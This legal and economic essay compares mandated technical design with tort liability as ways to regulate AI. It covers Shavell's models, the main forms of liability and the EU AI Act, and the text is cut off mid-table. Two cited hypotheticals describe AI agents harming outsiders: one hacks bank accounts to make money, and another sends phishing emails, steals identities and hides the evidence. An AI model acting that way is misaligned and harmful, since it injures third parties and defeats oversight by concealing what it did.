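# Regulating AI by Mandated Technical Design or by Liability for Harm

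## Two ways for law to control a risk

Governments can use two broad kinds of law to get AI developers to take care. The first prescribes how developers build a system. It might require a shutdown control or a log of the system's actions, and a developer who leaves out a required feature breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. The second leaves the design to the developer and makes the developer pay when the system hurts someone or destroys their property. Lawyers call the payment damages and the duty to pay it liability. Most liability for accidents falls under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries between private parties.

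Both approaches predate AI. Fire codes require sprinklers and marked exits, and courts award damages for car crashes and spoiled food. The terms people now use to argue about AI come from those fields, and using them takes some care because a single law often contains several of the types.

### Why a firm left alone takes too little care

A precaution costs the firm money, while the accident it prevents often harms somebody else. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) uses the textbook case of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of damage to a neighbour, which a $100 scrubber would prevent. Buying the scrubber would leave society $900 better off but the factory $100 worse off. "Externality" is the economists' term for harm that a firm causes but does not pay for.

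The neighbour could pay the factory between $100 and $1,000 to install the scrubber, and both would gain. Shavell gives several reasons why such bargains mostly don't happen. Victims may be too numerous to organise, may not know that they are at risk, or may not know in advance who will injure them, as in a road accident between strangers. Some AI accidents would also involve strangers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. The account holders never dealt with the developer and had no chance to bargain over its safeguards.

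In the standard model, a firm spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm an accident does. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and the right amount of care minimizes this sum. A firm that faces no law pays only *x*, so it spends nothing on care.

Some invented figures show how law changes a firm's choice of safety guard. Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm, and the firm can fit no guard, a basic one or an elaborate one. The last four columns give the firm's own expected cost under four legal regimes.

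| Precaution | Spending | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | No law | Basic guard compulsory, $30,000 fine | Damages after every accident | Damages only if the firm spent under $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Basic guard | $20,000 | 2% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Elaborate guard | $60,000 | 1.5% | $75,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |

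With no law, the first row is the cheapest for the firm. Under each of the other regimes, the basic guard is the cheapest for the firm and also the best for society.

The fine and the damages achieve the same result in different ways. A fine only has to make breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a firm that will install $1,000 fire extinguishers if it is certain to be fined more than $1,000 for not doing so. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the $30,000 fine in the table amounts to an expected $15,000, and skipping the guard becomes the cheaper option. Damages make the firm pay for the harm it causes, so it weighs the same costs that society would. Nobody in government has to work out beforehand that the basic guard is the right one, and Shavell's comparison of the two tools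 depends partly on who has that knowledge.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The last two columns of the table correspond to the two basic forms of liability.

Negligence is liability that arises only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent and has to pay damages, but an attentive driver in a well-kept car who hits the cyclist because a tyre burst does not. The court decides what level of care was due and compares it with what the defendant did. This is the ordinary rule for accidents, and it already covers AI developers because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract.

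Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. If a demolition firm's blast cracks a neighbour's wall, the firm pays even if its crew followed every proper procedure. American courts reserve this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. They consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think building very capable AI systems could conceivably qualify, though courts are slow to add to the list.

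Strict liability and negligence both lead the firm in the table to install the same basic guard, which leaves a 2% chance of a $1 million loss, or $20,000 on average. The firm bears that loss under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. A firm deciding whether to open a second plant of the same kind therefore counts $40,000 of safety costs under strict liability, which is the true figure, but only $20,000 under negligence. Shavell concludes that under negligence, firms can be careful and still do too much of a dangerous activity. A rule that makes the guard compulsory has the same weakness, since a firm that obeys it owes nothing more.

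Product liability is the maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. If a kettle's handle comes off and boiling water scalds the person holding it, that person can claim from the manufacturer, even if a shop sold the kettle. The handle may have come off because a worker fitted it badly, or because the drawings specified a handle too weak for a full kettle. The second fault is a design defect, which is a flaw in the plan of a product, shared by every unit, that makes it less safe than the law requires. van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that differ from one American state to the next. This is more accurate than the common description of product liability as strict.

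### Three ways to write a safety rule

A design mandate is a legal duty to build a named technical feature or limit into a product, whether or not the product ever harms anyone. The law has to name the feature, so a general duty to make a product "safe" or "secure" is not a design mandate, however heavy the penalty. The feature also has to be in the product, so a duty to train staff doesn't count. A rule that an electric bicycle's motor must cut out above a set speed is a design mandate because it builds a limit into the product. An existing example in AI law is California's AI Transparency Act, which, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), requires developers of generative models to enable digital watermarking, meaning marks in the output that identify it as machine-made.

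A performance standard sets a result the product must achieve and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a firm to assess its own risks and plan for them, without specifying the design or the result.

Crash protection in cars can illustrate all three kinds of rule. The American rule on protecting people inside a car, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, contains a design mandate that every passenger car built since September 1, 1997 have airbags for the driver and the right front passenger. It also contains performance standards. A test laboratory drives the car into a fixed barrier at speeds up to 48 km/h (56 km/h for some cars) with instrumented dummies in the front seats. In the newer version of the test, a head-injury score computed from the acceleration of the dummy's head may not exceed 700, and the chest's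 acceleration may not exceed 60 times that of gravity for more than three milliseconds in total. The maker may choose how to meet these limits. A management-based rule for the same hazard would require each maker to study how its cars injure people, write a crash-safety plan, follow it and keep records. Food safety law takes this approach, though Standard No. 208 does not.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), who named this type of rule, describe the American system for meat and poultry plants in *Management-Based Regulation*. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and write down how it will check the limit and what it will do when a batch fails. Regulators publish examples but don't prescribe particular limits or machines. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three types of rule by the stage of production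 they apply to. Management-based rules apply to the firm's planning, technology-based rules to its actions, and performance standards to its output. Their "technology-based" category is somewhat wider than a design mandate, because it includes steps that staff must follow as well as features of the product.

A single law can move between the types over time. From September 1986, a rising share of each maker's cars (10%, then 25%, then 40%) had to protect people in the front seats in a head-on crash without any action on their part. Either an airbag or a self-fastening belt met this requirement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a car counted as one and a half cars towards the quota if it protected the driver without any kind of belt and the front passenger by any automatic means. Automatic protection became compulsory in all cars from September 1989, and airbags became compulsory by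 1997. Regulators thus first required a result, then rewarded one way of achieving it, and finally required that way, while keeping the limits on crash forces throughout.

### When the law acts, and what sets it off

Writers on AI policy often call design rules *ex ante* (before harm occurs) and liability *ex post* (after harm occurs). The labels are useful, but they conflate when the law can step in with what must have happened for it to do so.

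Shavell distinguishes three points at which the state can intervene. It can intervene before a dangerous act, as when it refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can intervene after the act whether or not harm results, as when it fines a hotel for opening without the sprinklers the law requires. Or it can wait until harm has happened, as tort law does. People tend to misclassify the hotel fine because it comes after the act, although it doesn't depend on harm. Most design mandates work like the hotel fine. They rarely stop a manufacturer physically from selling a noncompliant product, but they threaten a penalty for selling it.

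What sets the law off is a separate matter. It may be a missing feature, a bad result or a lack of care, and each of these can bring the law in early or late:

| What sets the law off | Law can act before anyone is hurt | Law acts only after harm |
|---|---|---|
| A missing feature | Fine for selling a car without an airbag | Court ruling that a product lacked a safer design |
| A bad result | Order to fix a car whose crash-test dummy took too much force | Strict liability |
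| A lack of care | Penalty for a meat plant with no proper hazard plan | Negligence |

The table also shows why "rules against lawsuits" describes the choice poorly. A negligence suit and a fine for a missing hazard plan both depend on whether the firm took care over safety. Negligence and strict liability both apply after harm has occurred, but strict liability does not depend on how careful the firm was.

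Although liability is called *ex post*, it can also prevent harm. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing, pre-release testing and capability limits as preventive, and incident reports and takedown duties as responsive. They classify tort liability as both. A court acts after the harm, but a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to install safeguards beforehand.

The stage a rule is about can also differ from the moment someone checks compliance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) uses the example of a bank that approves loans with an algorithm. A rule might concern the trained algorithm as it stood before the bank put it to use. The regulator could inspect it at that point, or save money and look only if something goes wrong later. Either way, the regulator is judging whether the algorithm was acceptable before its first loan. A regulator who instead judges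 the bank by the number of defaults is applying a different kind of rule, and may end up punishing the bank for a recession. This distinction has some practical importance for software, because a regulator can test a finished model before its release, whereas a loan officer's judgement has no complete written form that anyone could inspect in advance.

A third question is who brings the case. Public officials usually enforce safety rules and injured people usually bring tort suits, but other arrangements are possible. A private party can obtain an injunction, which is a court order to stop or change a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, people who live next door to someone with ferocious dogs can go to court before the dogs bite anyone.

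### Hard cases

A licence requirement may contain no design control at all, although it looks like the strictest form of design control. It means a firm needs permission before it can proceed, but does not by itself determine what the firm must show to get that permission. A restaurant may have to pass an inspection before it opens, and the inspector may check for a fire door (a design mandate), a kitchen below a certain bacterial count (a performance standard) or a written hygiene plan (a management-based rule). A proposal to license AI developers is therefore incomplete until it lists the conditions for getting a licence.

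A duty to publish a safety plan is harder to categorize, and Coglianese and Lazer would classify it by its purpose. If legislators want the public to be better informed, publication is the law's goal, and any type of rule can serve it, such as one that fixes the exact wording of a label. If they want managers to notice risks and address them, the duty is a basic management-based rule. Most real management-based rules go further and require the firm to act on what it finds. If the firm must follow the plan it publishes, and the plan promises a particular safeguard, the firm has in effect written a design rule for itself, which it can change at any time unless the law restricts changes.

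Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, and several proposals attach legal consequences to a threshold of it. Usually the threshold only determines who has to obey some other rule. American chemical safety law similarly requires a hazard analysis only from firms that hold more than a specified quantity of a listed substance. A flat ban on training any model above the threshold, however, would be a design mandate, because it would set a specific technical limit that applies before any harm occurs. It fits that definition a little awkwardly, since it would restrict how the developer makes the product and only indirectly what the product can do.

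A public authority can also fine a firm because harm occurred. Shavell groups such fines with tort law, since both apply only after harm occurs. Coglianese classifies rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. In this scheme, general duties to avoid harm and liability for it belong to the same category, because both concern ends and the whole problem. (A limit on the force on a crash-test dummy's chest also concerns an end, but only one link in the chain that leads to a passenger's death.) The fine is still not liability in the sense of a duty to compensate, because the state keeps the money. That hardly matters for the firm's incentives, since a fine equal to the harm, imposed every time, gives the same reason for care as strict liability. A fine can also supplement damages. Damages for a death tend to follow lost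 earnings, so they are low for small children and the elderly. Shavell suggests adding a fine, which would increase what the firm pays without changing what the family receives.

The distinction between mandates and liability is hardest to maintain when a court rules that a product lacked a safer design. Suppose a portable heater falls over and sets fire to a carpet, and the jury finds that the heater should have had a switch that cuts the power when it tips. This is a liability suit, since it begins with harm and ends with damages. But the manufacturer lost because the heater lacked a feature. Every heater of that model lacks it, so the manufacturer now knows that another jury may reach the same finding after another fire. The manufacturer and its competitors will probably add the switch. In effect, the verdict is a design rule, made after the fire by jurors who considered only one accident.

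The verdict is weaker than a mandate in that the manufacturer may keep selling the old model and pay for the fires, which a mandate would forbid, and another jury may find nothing wrong with the heater. It is harsher in that it makes the manufacturer liable for a heater that left the factory before anyone had said it needed a switch, whereas the airbag rule applied to cars built from a fixed date, with years of notice. How much hindsight the law allows depends on the legal test for a defect, which varies from place to place.

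### Most laws are mixtures

Few rules take a single approach. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites an earlier paper by Coglianese and two colleagues for the view that pure design standards and pure performance standards are the ends of a spectrum, and that agencies usually pick a point between them according to how much discretion they want to leave to firms. Rules also mix in approaches outside that spectrum. The meat-plant system mainly regulates planning, but it also regulates results, because a plant with an impeccable plan still breaks the rules if it ships contaminated meat. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which is the language of negligence. The Act also mandated risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which are management-based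 requirements.

The paragraph of Standard No. 208 that made airbags compulsory combines all three triggers. The maker must fit an airbag, and the car must use it to meet the limits on crash forces, so a car with an airbag that inflates too late still fails. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, however, a car does not count as non-compliant if its maker can show that, exercising due care, it had no reason to know of the fault.

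## The economic test for choosing between rules and liability

In the invented table of safety guards, a compulsory guard and a threat of damages both led the firm to the best choice, because the table assumed that legislators knew which guard was best and that the firm always paid for the accidents it caused. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, dropped those assumptions and concluded that the choice between rules and liability depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

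Liability is the better choice when the firm understands the risk better than officials do, because it lets the firm choose its own precautions. Regulation works better when the firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. A company with $1 million has no more to lose from a $50 million accident than from a $1 million one, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Regulation also works better when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't tell who hurt them or each lost too little to bother. Administrative cost tends to favour liability, since courts only get involved after an accident, while inspectors also have to check firms that never have one.

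In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) tentatively suggested that existing law roughly follows this logic. If someone chops down a tree and it lands on a neighbour's garage, that person knew more about the tree than any official could, can probably pay for the damage, and can't plausibly blame anyone else. The law leaves such accidents almost entirely to tort liability. A worker's lung cancer, by contrast, might come from the workplace, X-rays or natural causes. It may appear decades after the exposure, and judging the risk takes medical expertise. The law relies much more on regulation for risks of this kind.

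### The model

Shavell's model covers knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a suit, but not administrative cost. As before, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. Each firm's socially optimal spending on care minimises *x + p(x)h*.

Firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across firms. Every firm has assets *y*, and if it does harm, there is a probability *q* that someone sues. A firm that loses a suit pays either the full harm or everything it has, whichever is less. Under liability, then, the firm minimises

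*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

The firm therefore behaves as if the harm were only *q · min(h, y)*. If it could do $100,000 of harm, has $60,000 in assets and expects to be sued half the time, it takes only as much care as a $30,000 accident would warrant, which is too little. But liability still makes more dangerous firms more careful, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

A regulator that can't observe each firm's *h* has to set one standard, *s*, for all of them. The best it can do is minimise *s + p(s)E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm. That standard is right for a firm of average danger, too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

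When both instruments apply, a firm spends the greater of what the standard requires and what liability alone would lead it to spend. This lets the regulator lower the standard. A lower standard would reduce every firm's care if regulation were the only instrument, but with liability in place it reduces care only among the lower-risk firms, and the old standard required too much care from many of those.

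### A worked example

Shavell supposes that a firm's potential harm, *h*, is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. If the firm spends *x* dollars on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, so every extra $10 cuts that chance by about 63%. The firm should spend until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, which happens when *0.1 · e^(−0.1x) · h = 1*, or *x = 10 ln(0.1h)*. That comes to $69.08 for the safest firm and $92.10 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so a regulator using a standard alone sets the required spending at $86.12.

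Under liability alone, *q · min(h, y)* replaces *h* in the formula. Shavell works through three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The standards in the table are his, and the average costs to society (care plus expected harm, per firm) follow from his formulas. If every firm took exactly the right care, the average cost would be $94.62.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Cost, liability alone | Cost, standard of $86.12 alone | Best standard alongside liability | Cost, both together | Firms that the joint standard makes more careful |
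|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.73 | $96.12 | $70 | $94.73 | Those with potential harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.17 | $96.12 | $76 | $96.04 | Those with potential harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.44 | $96.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 | All |

In the bottom row, liability is so weak that it would lead even the most dangerous firm to spend only about $80 on care. All the benefit comes from the standard, and adding liability doesn't change how much care any firm takes. In the top row, nearly all the benefit comes from liability, and the $70 standard saves society about a tenth of a cent per firm. In the middle row, liability alone and regulation alone perform almost equally well. Shavell reports that liability alone does better there, but by his formulas it does about five cents worse.

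In general, liability alone is best if firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, since every firm then chooses the right level of care. If one of those conditions fails moderately, the best policy combines liability with regulation and sets a lower standard than regulation alone would need. If liability is very weak, regulation alone does as well as the combination. Regulation also compares better with liability when firms are similar, because a single standard then fits most of them.

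The sums at stake in the example are small. In the bottom row, regulation beats liability by $3.32 a firm, so a $4 inspection of each firm would more than offset the gain. Administrative cost can therefore determine which approach is better, even when the other three considerations all favor the same one.

### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

So far each firm has known exactly how much harm it could do, but Shavell also considers a case where it knows only part of the harm. That part depends on the firm's own circumstances and ranges from $0 to $90,000, and only the firm knows it. The other part is the same for every firm, and only the regulator knows whether it is $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The regulator's information may be too technical to pass on, so firms act as if this part were the average, $10,000. Each firm has $80,000 and faces a 90% chance of being sued.

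| Part known only to the regulator | Best standard, regulation alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $84.12 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $87.80 | $81 |

If the hidden part is zero, firms overestimate the danger and already take more than enough care, so the regulator should not set a standard. If it is $20,000, they underestimate the danger, and the standard must be much stricter. It should still be below $87.80, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. In this example, liability alone works better than regulation alone. If the hidden danger were much larger than firms suspect, regulation alone would work better than liability alone, and could even be better than using both.

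Firms may know more about their own products while the state knows more about a danger they all share, so the question of who knows more may have two answers for the same industry.

### Unpredictable courts and unequal wealth

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason for combining regulation with liability. Under negligence, a firm may not know in advance how much care a court will demand. This reason applies even if every firm can pay damages and every victim sues.

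The firm then minimises *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*, where *C(x)* is the cost of care, *A(x)* is the expected cost of accidents and *R(x)* is the chance that a court finds the firm careless. Uncertainty has two opposing effects on the firm's care. The firm expects to escape paying for some accidents, so it gains only part of the benefit of preventing them and has less reason to be careful. But more care also improves its chance of winning in court, which gives it a reason to be more careful. The firm takes too little care if courts are very unpredictable, because a little extra care hardly changes the odds, and too much if they are nearly predictable, because a small margin of extra care almost guarantees a win.

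A minimum standard always raises care in this model, so it helps only in the first situation. It should be set below the ideal level, because firms that still fear liability will exceed it. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), an earlier version of the same paper, gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty, since courts had little experience of what careful work in that field looked like. AI developers are in a similar position now. The paper also finds that firms take too little care if they expect courts to demand far too little.

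Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both models. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a regulator could reach the ideal result by setting the standard at the ideal level and abolishing liability, so the model gives no reason to use liability. Against Shavell, Schmitz pointed out that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages to *h/q*, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the share of victims who sue. If only half sue, each of them receives damages of twice the harm. If courts do this and all firms are equally rich, combining regulation and liability never helps. Regulation alone is best if the firms' wealth is below a certain level, and liability alone is best if it is above that level.

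Schmitz gives a better argument for combining standards with liability, based on differences in wealth between firms. A standard controls firms too poor to be deterred by damages, while liability makes rich firms take extra care where they could do more harm. The best joint standard is again lower than the best standard alone. If the law could set a separate standard for each level of wealth, the best policy would regulate poor firms and leave rich ones to the courts. This counts against proposals to exempt small AI developers from safety rules, which would do the reverse. Such an exemption could still make sense if small developers did less harm, a possibility Schmitz's model excludes by assuming that wealth and harm are unrelated.

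### Models built for AI

Economists who have applied this kind of model to AI recommend different policies, sometimes in successive versions of the same paper. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders is uncertain. They find that neither requiring government approval nor mandating testing is enough alone, but that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best possible result if testing is cheap. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, a summary for general readers, specifies that this liability is limited.

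The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the state a larger role. In its model, Pigouvian taxes, which charge a firm for the harm it imposes on others, fail because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each developer believes. Under the policy the paper proposes instead, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or to require a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. This policy achieves the best possible result in the model. The objection to taxes also applies to damages, since a developer that expects its product to do no harm expects to pay nothing.

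Chen and colleagues separate ordinary accidents from extreme ones. In their model, a well-designed liability rule produces the right degree of autonomy in AI products and the right amount of general safety research by firms. Courts may even do well to award more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, because this discourages excessive autonomy. For extreme accidents, rules that limit the risk can do better than liability, because full liability is impractical and liability can't produce the ideal amount of research aimed specifically at preventing them.

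Other economic models address which firm in the supply chain the law should target. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular field. A weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no standard would. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), holding the model provider liable gives it a reason to ensure that the companies building on its model invest at least a minimum in safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for that investment. In one case, the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees, and safety spending doesn't change.

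These results describe simplified markets, and nobody has yet tested them against data on AI accidents. They still cast doubt on the assumption that a single firm creates the risk, understands it and chooses the precautions.

### Who knows more about the risks of AI?

The more familiar argument favors leaving safety decisions to developers. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that governments have limited expertise in managing AI risk and that liability uses the companies' expertise. Developers can best judge whether to change a system's architecture, do more research on controlling it or test it longer before release. Weil adds that a prescriptive rule requires politicians to agree in advance on how large the risk is, while liability lets them disagree and wait to see what injuries occur.

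An early draft of the EU's AI Act offers some evidence for this view. It required the data for certain systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, object that these criteria conflict with basic statistical ideas in machine learning. To know whether a dataset is free of errors, for instance, a developer would need the truth to compare it with. Even a perfect dataset becomes outdated as the world changes. They also doubt the draft's requirement for human oversight, because many systems produce more outputs than people can check, and people may react too slowly to prevent harm. They prefer to rely mainly on liability, divided between developers and the businesses that use their systems.

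Officials can write a bad rule and still know something important. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars, including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, argue that regulating in advance lets society take a collective approach to the design of AI and prevent harm instead of just compensating for it. Shavell's two-part example shows when regulating in advance would matter. A government might learn from intelligence work that criminals are preparing to misuse a certain kind of model, or it might collect accident reports from companies that would never share them with each other. Each developer would then underestimate a danger common to all of them. Officials could recognize that danger without understanding a particular model better than the engineers who trained it.

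Weil's argument about disagreement also has a gap. Politicians may not need to agree on the size of the risk for liability to work, but the developer does need to take the risk seriously. If the most optimistic company is also the first to release a dangerous system, the threat of damages is weakest for the company that most needs deterring. Guerreiro and colleagues' sandbox is an attempt to address this, since it produces evidence before public release and doesn't depend on the developer's opinion.

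The form of liability also matters. Strict liability makes the developer weigh every precaution it can think of, including ones no court has heard of. Negligence makes less use of what the developer knows. Weil expects courts to ask whether a company applied well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Shavell similarly argues that courts find it hard to include research and development in their definition of reasonable care. Under negligence, a company could therefore follow every accepted practice, spend too little on finding better ones, and not be liable for the harm that results.

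Developers probably know more than regulators about how to make a given system safer, but it is much less clear that they know more about how much harm it could do to outsiders. The developer of a general-purpose model may know especially little about this, because another company may install the model in a hospital or bank that the developer knows little about. Shavell's basic model assumes that each firm knows its own *h*, the harm it could cause, and that assumption looks doubtful for general-purpose AI.

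### Whether a developer can pay and whether anyone will sue

A large AI company can pay the damages for an ordinary accident, but a small start-up may not be able to. Schmitz found that rules and liability are useful together when firms differ in wealth in this way. Even the richest developer could not pay the full damages for the largest conceivable accidents, and insurance might not cover the rest.

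The chance of a suit varies just as widely. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car knows what happened and whom to sue. Weil describes a much harder case, in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. If they do, the user may have done nothing wrong, and under the Rhode Island law that Weil discusses, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Suits are also less likely when harm is spread over many people, since people rarely sue over a $20 loss, even when the losses total millions of dollars.

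Higher damages can make up for victims who don't sue, but only if the company can pay them. If one victim in four sues, courts should award four times the harm, and a company with $1 billion can pay that in full only for harms of up to $250 million. A low chance of suit therefore makes more companies judgment-proof. A rule that makes AI harms easier to trace, such as a duty to keep logs of what an agent does, would lead more victims to sue and leave fewer companies judgment-proof.

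### What each system costs to run

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses restaurants to illustrate the cost advantage of liability. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth buying. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500, and a regulator who inspects every restaurant pays this each time. Under negligence, a restaurant without sprinklers faces $4,000 in expected damages, so it buys them. A court then has to check only the 1% of restaurants that still have fires, at an expected cost of $5 per restaurant.

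Random inspections would narrow the gap but not close it. When restaurants install sprinklers, fires and lawsuits become rarer, but the regulator has to keep inspecting or the restaurants will stop complying. Because lawsuits arise only after harm, there are fewer of them than inspections, and courts can examine each case in more detail than an inspector would.

The example assumes that a court can check for sprinklers as cheaply as an inspector can, but litigation is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. An AI case could easily be more expensive than average, because both sides would need experts to explain what the model did and whether a different design would have prevented the harm.

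AI also differs from restaurants because one design can serve millions of users. A regulator that tests a model before release can check all of its copies at once, whereas an inspector has to visit each sprinkler system. That makes regulation cheaper for a handful of widely used models than for thousands of small applications. Frequent updates reduce this saving, since each one may require another test. Liability probably still costs less than regulation for rare accidents involving small applications, but it may not for popular models that cause many small accidents.

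### What the model leaves out

Shavell assumes that regulators aim only to minimise the total cost to society. As Shavell acknowledges, real regulators and legislators also respond to pressure from interest groups, so even a regulator that knows more about a risk than the companies it regulates may set a standard that is too strict or too lax. An established AI company might lobby for an expensive requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford, or for no requirement at all. Companies can also lobby over liability law, so political influence isn't always a reason to prefer liability.

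The model also leaves out who bears a loss. In the bottom row of the first table, adding liability to the $86.12 standard changes nobody's behaviour, so it has no value in the model. But a victim who has lost $50,000 could use it to recover the money. Shavell replies that insurance compensates people far more cheaply than lawsuits do, and that the main justification for liability must be its effect on behaviour. This is a good reply where potential victims have insurance, but it is less persuasive for harms that people don't insure against, and no payment can fully make up for a death or a serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines such partly compensated harms when people can also change how much they expose themselves to the danger. Negligence alone is then inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

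The model also measures care as a single amount of money, so its regulator can err only by requiring too much or too little. This simplification matters especially for design mandates, because a legislature that requires a shutdown control or a particular kind of log must also pick the right feature. If it picks badly, a developer can spend the full $86.12 without making its system any safer.

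## Design duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI systems mainly as products, much as European law has long treated toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set broad goals, called essential requirements, and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The manufacturer then checks the product, sometimes with an outside tester, and attaches the CE mark to declare that it complies. The Act gives nobody a right to damages. Someone injured by an AI product would instead seek them under the Product Liability Directive, which a later section covers.

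A hypothetical software company sells a program that reads job applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 and shows an employer's recruiters a ranked list. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### From risk class to CE mark

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. At the next level, providers may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet the essential requirements. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The listed uses include scoring exams, deciding on loans and sorting CVs, so the ranking program is high-risk. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as AI in a surgical robot. For chatbots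 and image generators, mostly only transparency duties apply, and for a spam filter, almost no duties apply.

Before selling the ranking program, the provider has to design it to meet Articles 9 to 15, set up a quality management system for its own work (Article 17), write a technical file, assess the program's conformity, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the program in an EU database. The provider of a hiring tool does the assessment itself under the Act's text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a CE mark on the ranking program will mean only that its maker considers it compliant. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

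A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices the limits are €35 million and 7%. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. Compliance could easily cost more than that, so the fine alone may not deter the poorer firms that, in Schmitz's model, most need regulation. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which is probably the greater threat to a small company with one product.

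Many of the requirements use words such as "appropriate", which give engineers little guidance. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Providers may also show compliance some other way. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write AI standards in ten areas.

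### Five broad requirements

Articles 12 and 14, on logs and human oversight, come closest to prescribing a design. The other five requirements are looser.

| Article | What the provider must do | What it could involve for the ranking program | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, test the system, and repeat this throughout its life | Listing the ways its scores could be unfair and deciding how much error is acceptable | Management-based |
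| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete | Checking whether the past hires it learned from include enough older applicants | Performance standard without a number, plus management-based duties |
| 11, documentation | Keep a technical file from which authorities can judge compliance | Describing the design, the data and the test results | Management-based |
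| 13, transparency | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions | Explaining what a score of 70 means and which jobs the tests covered | Performance standard without a number, plus a duty to inform |
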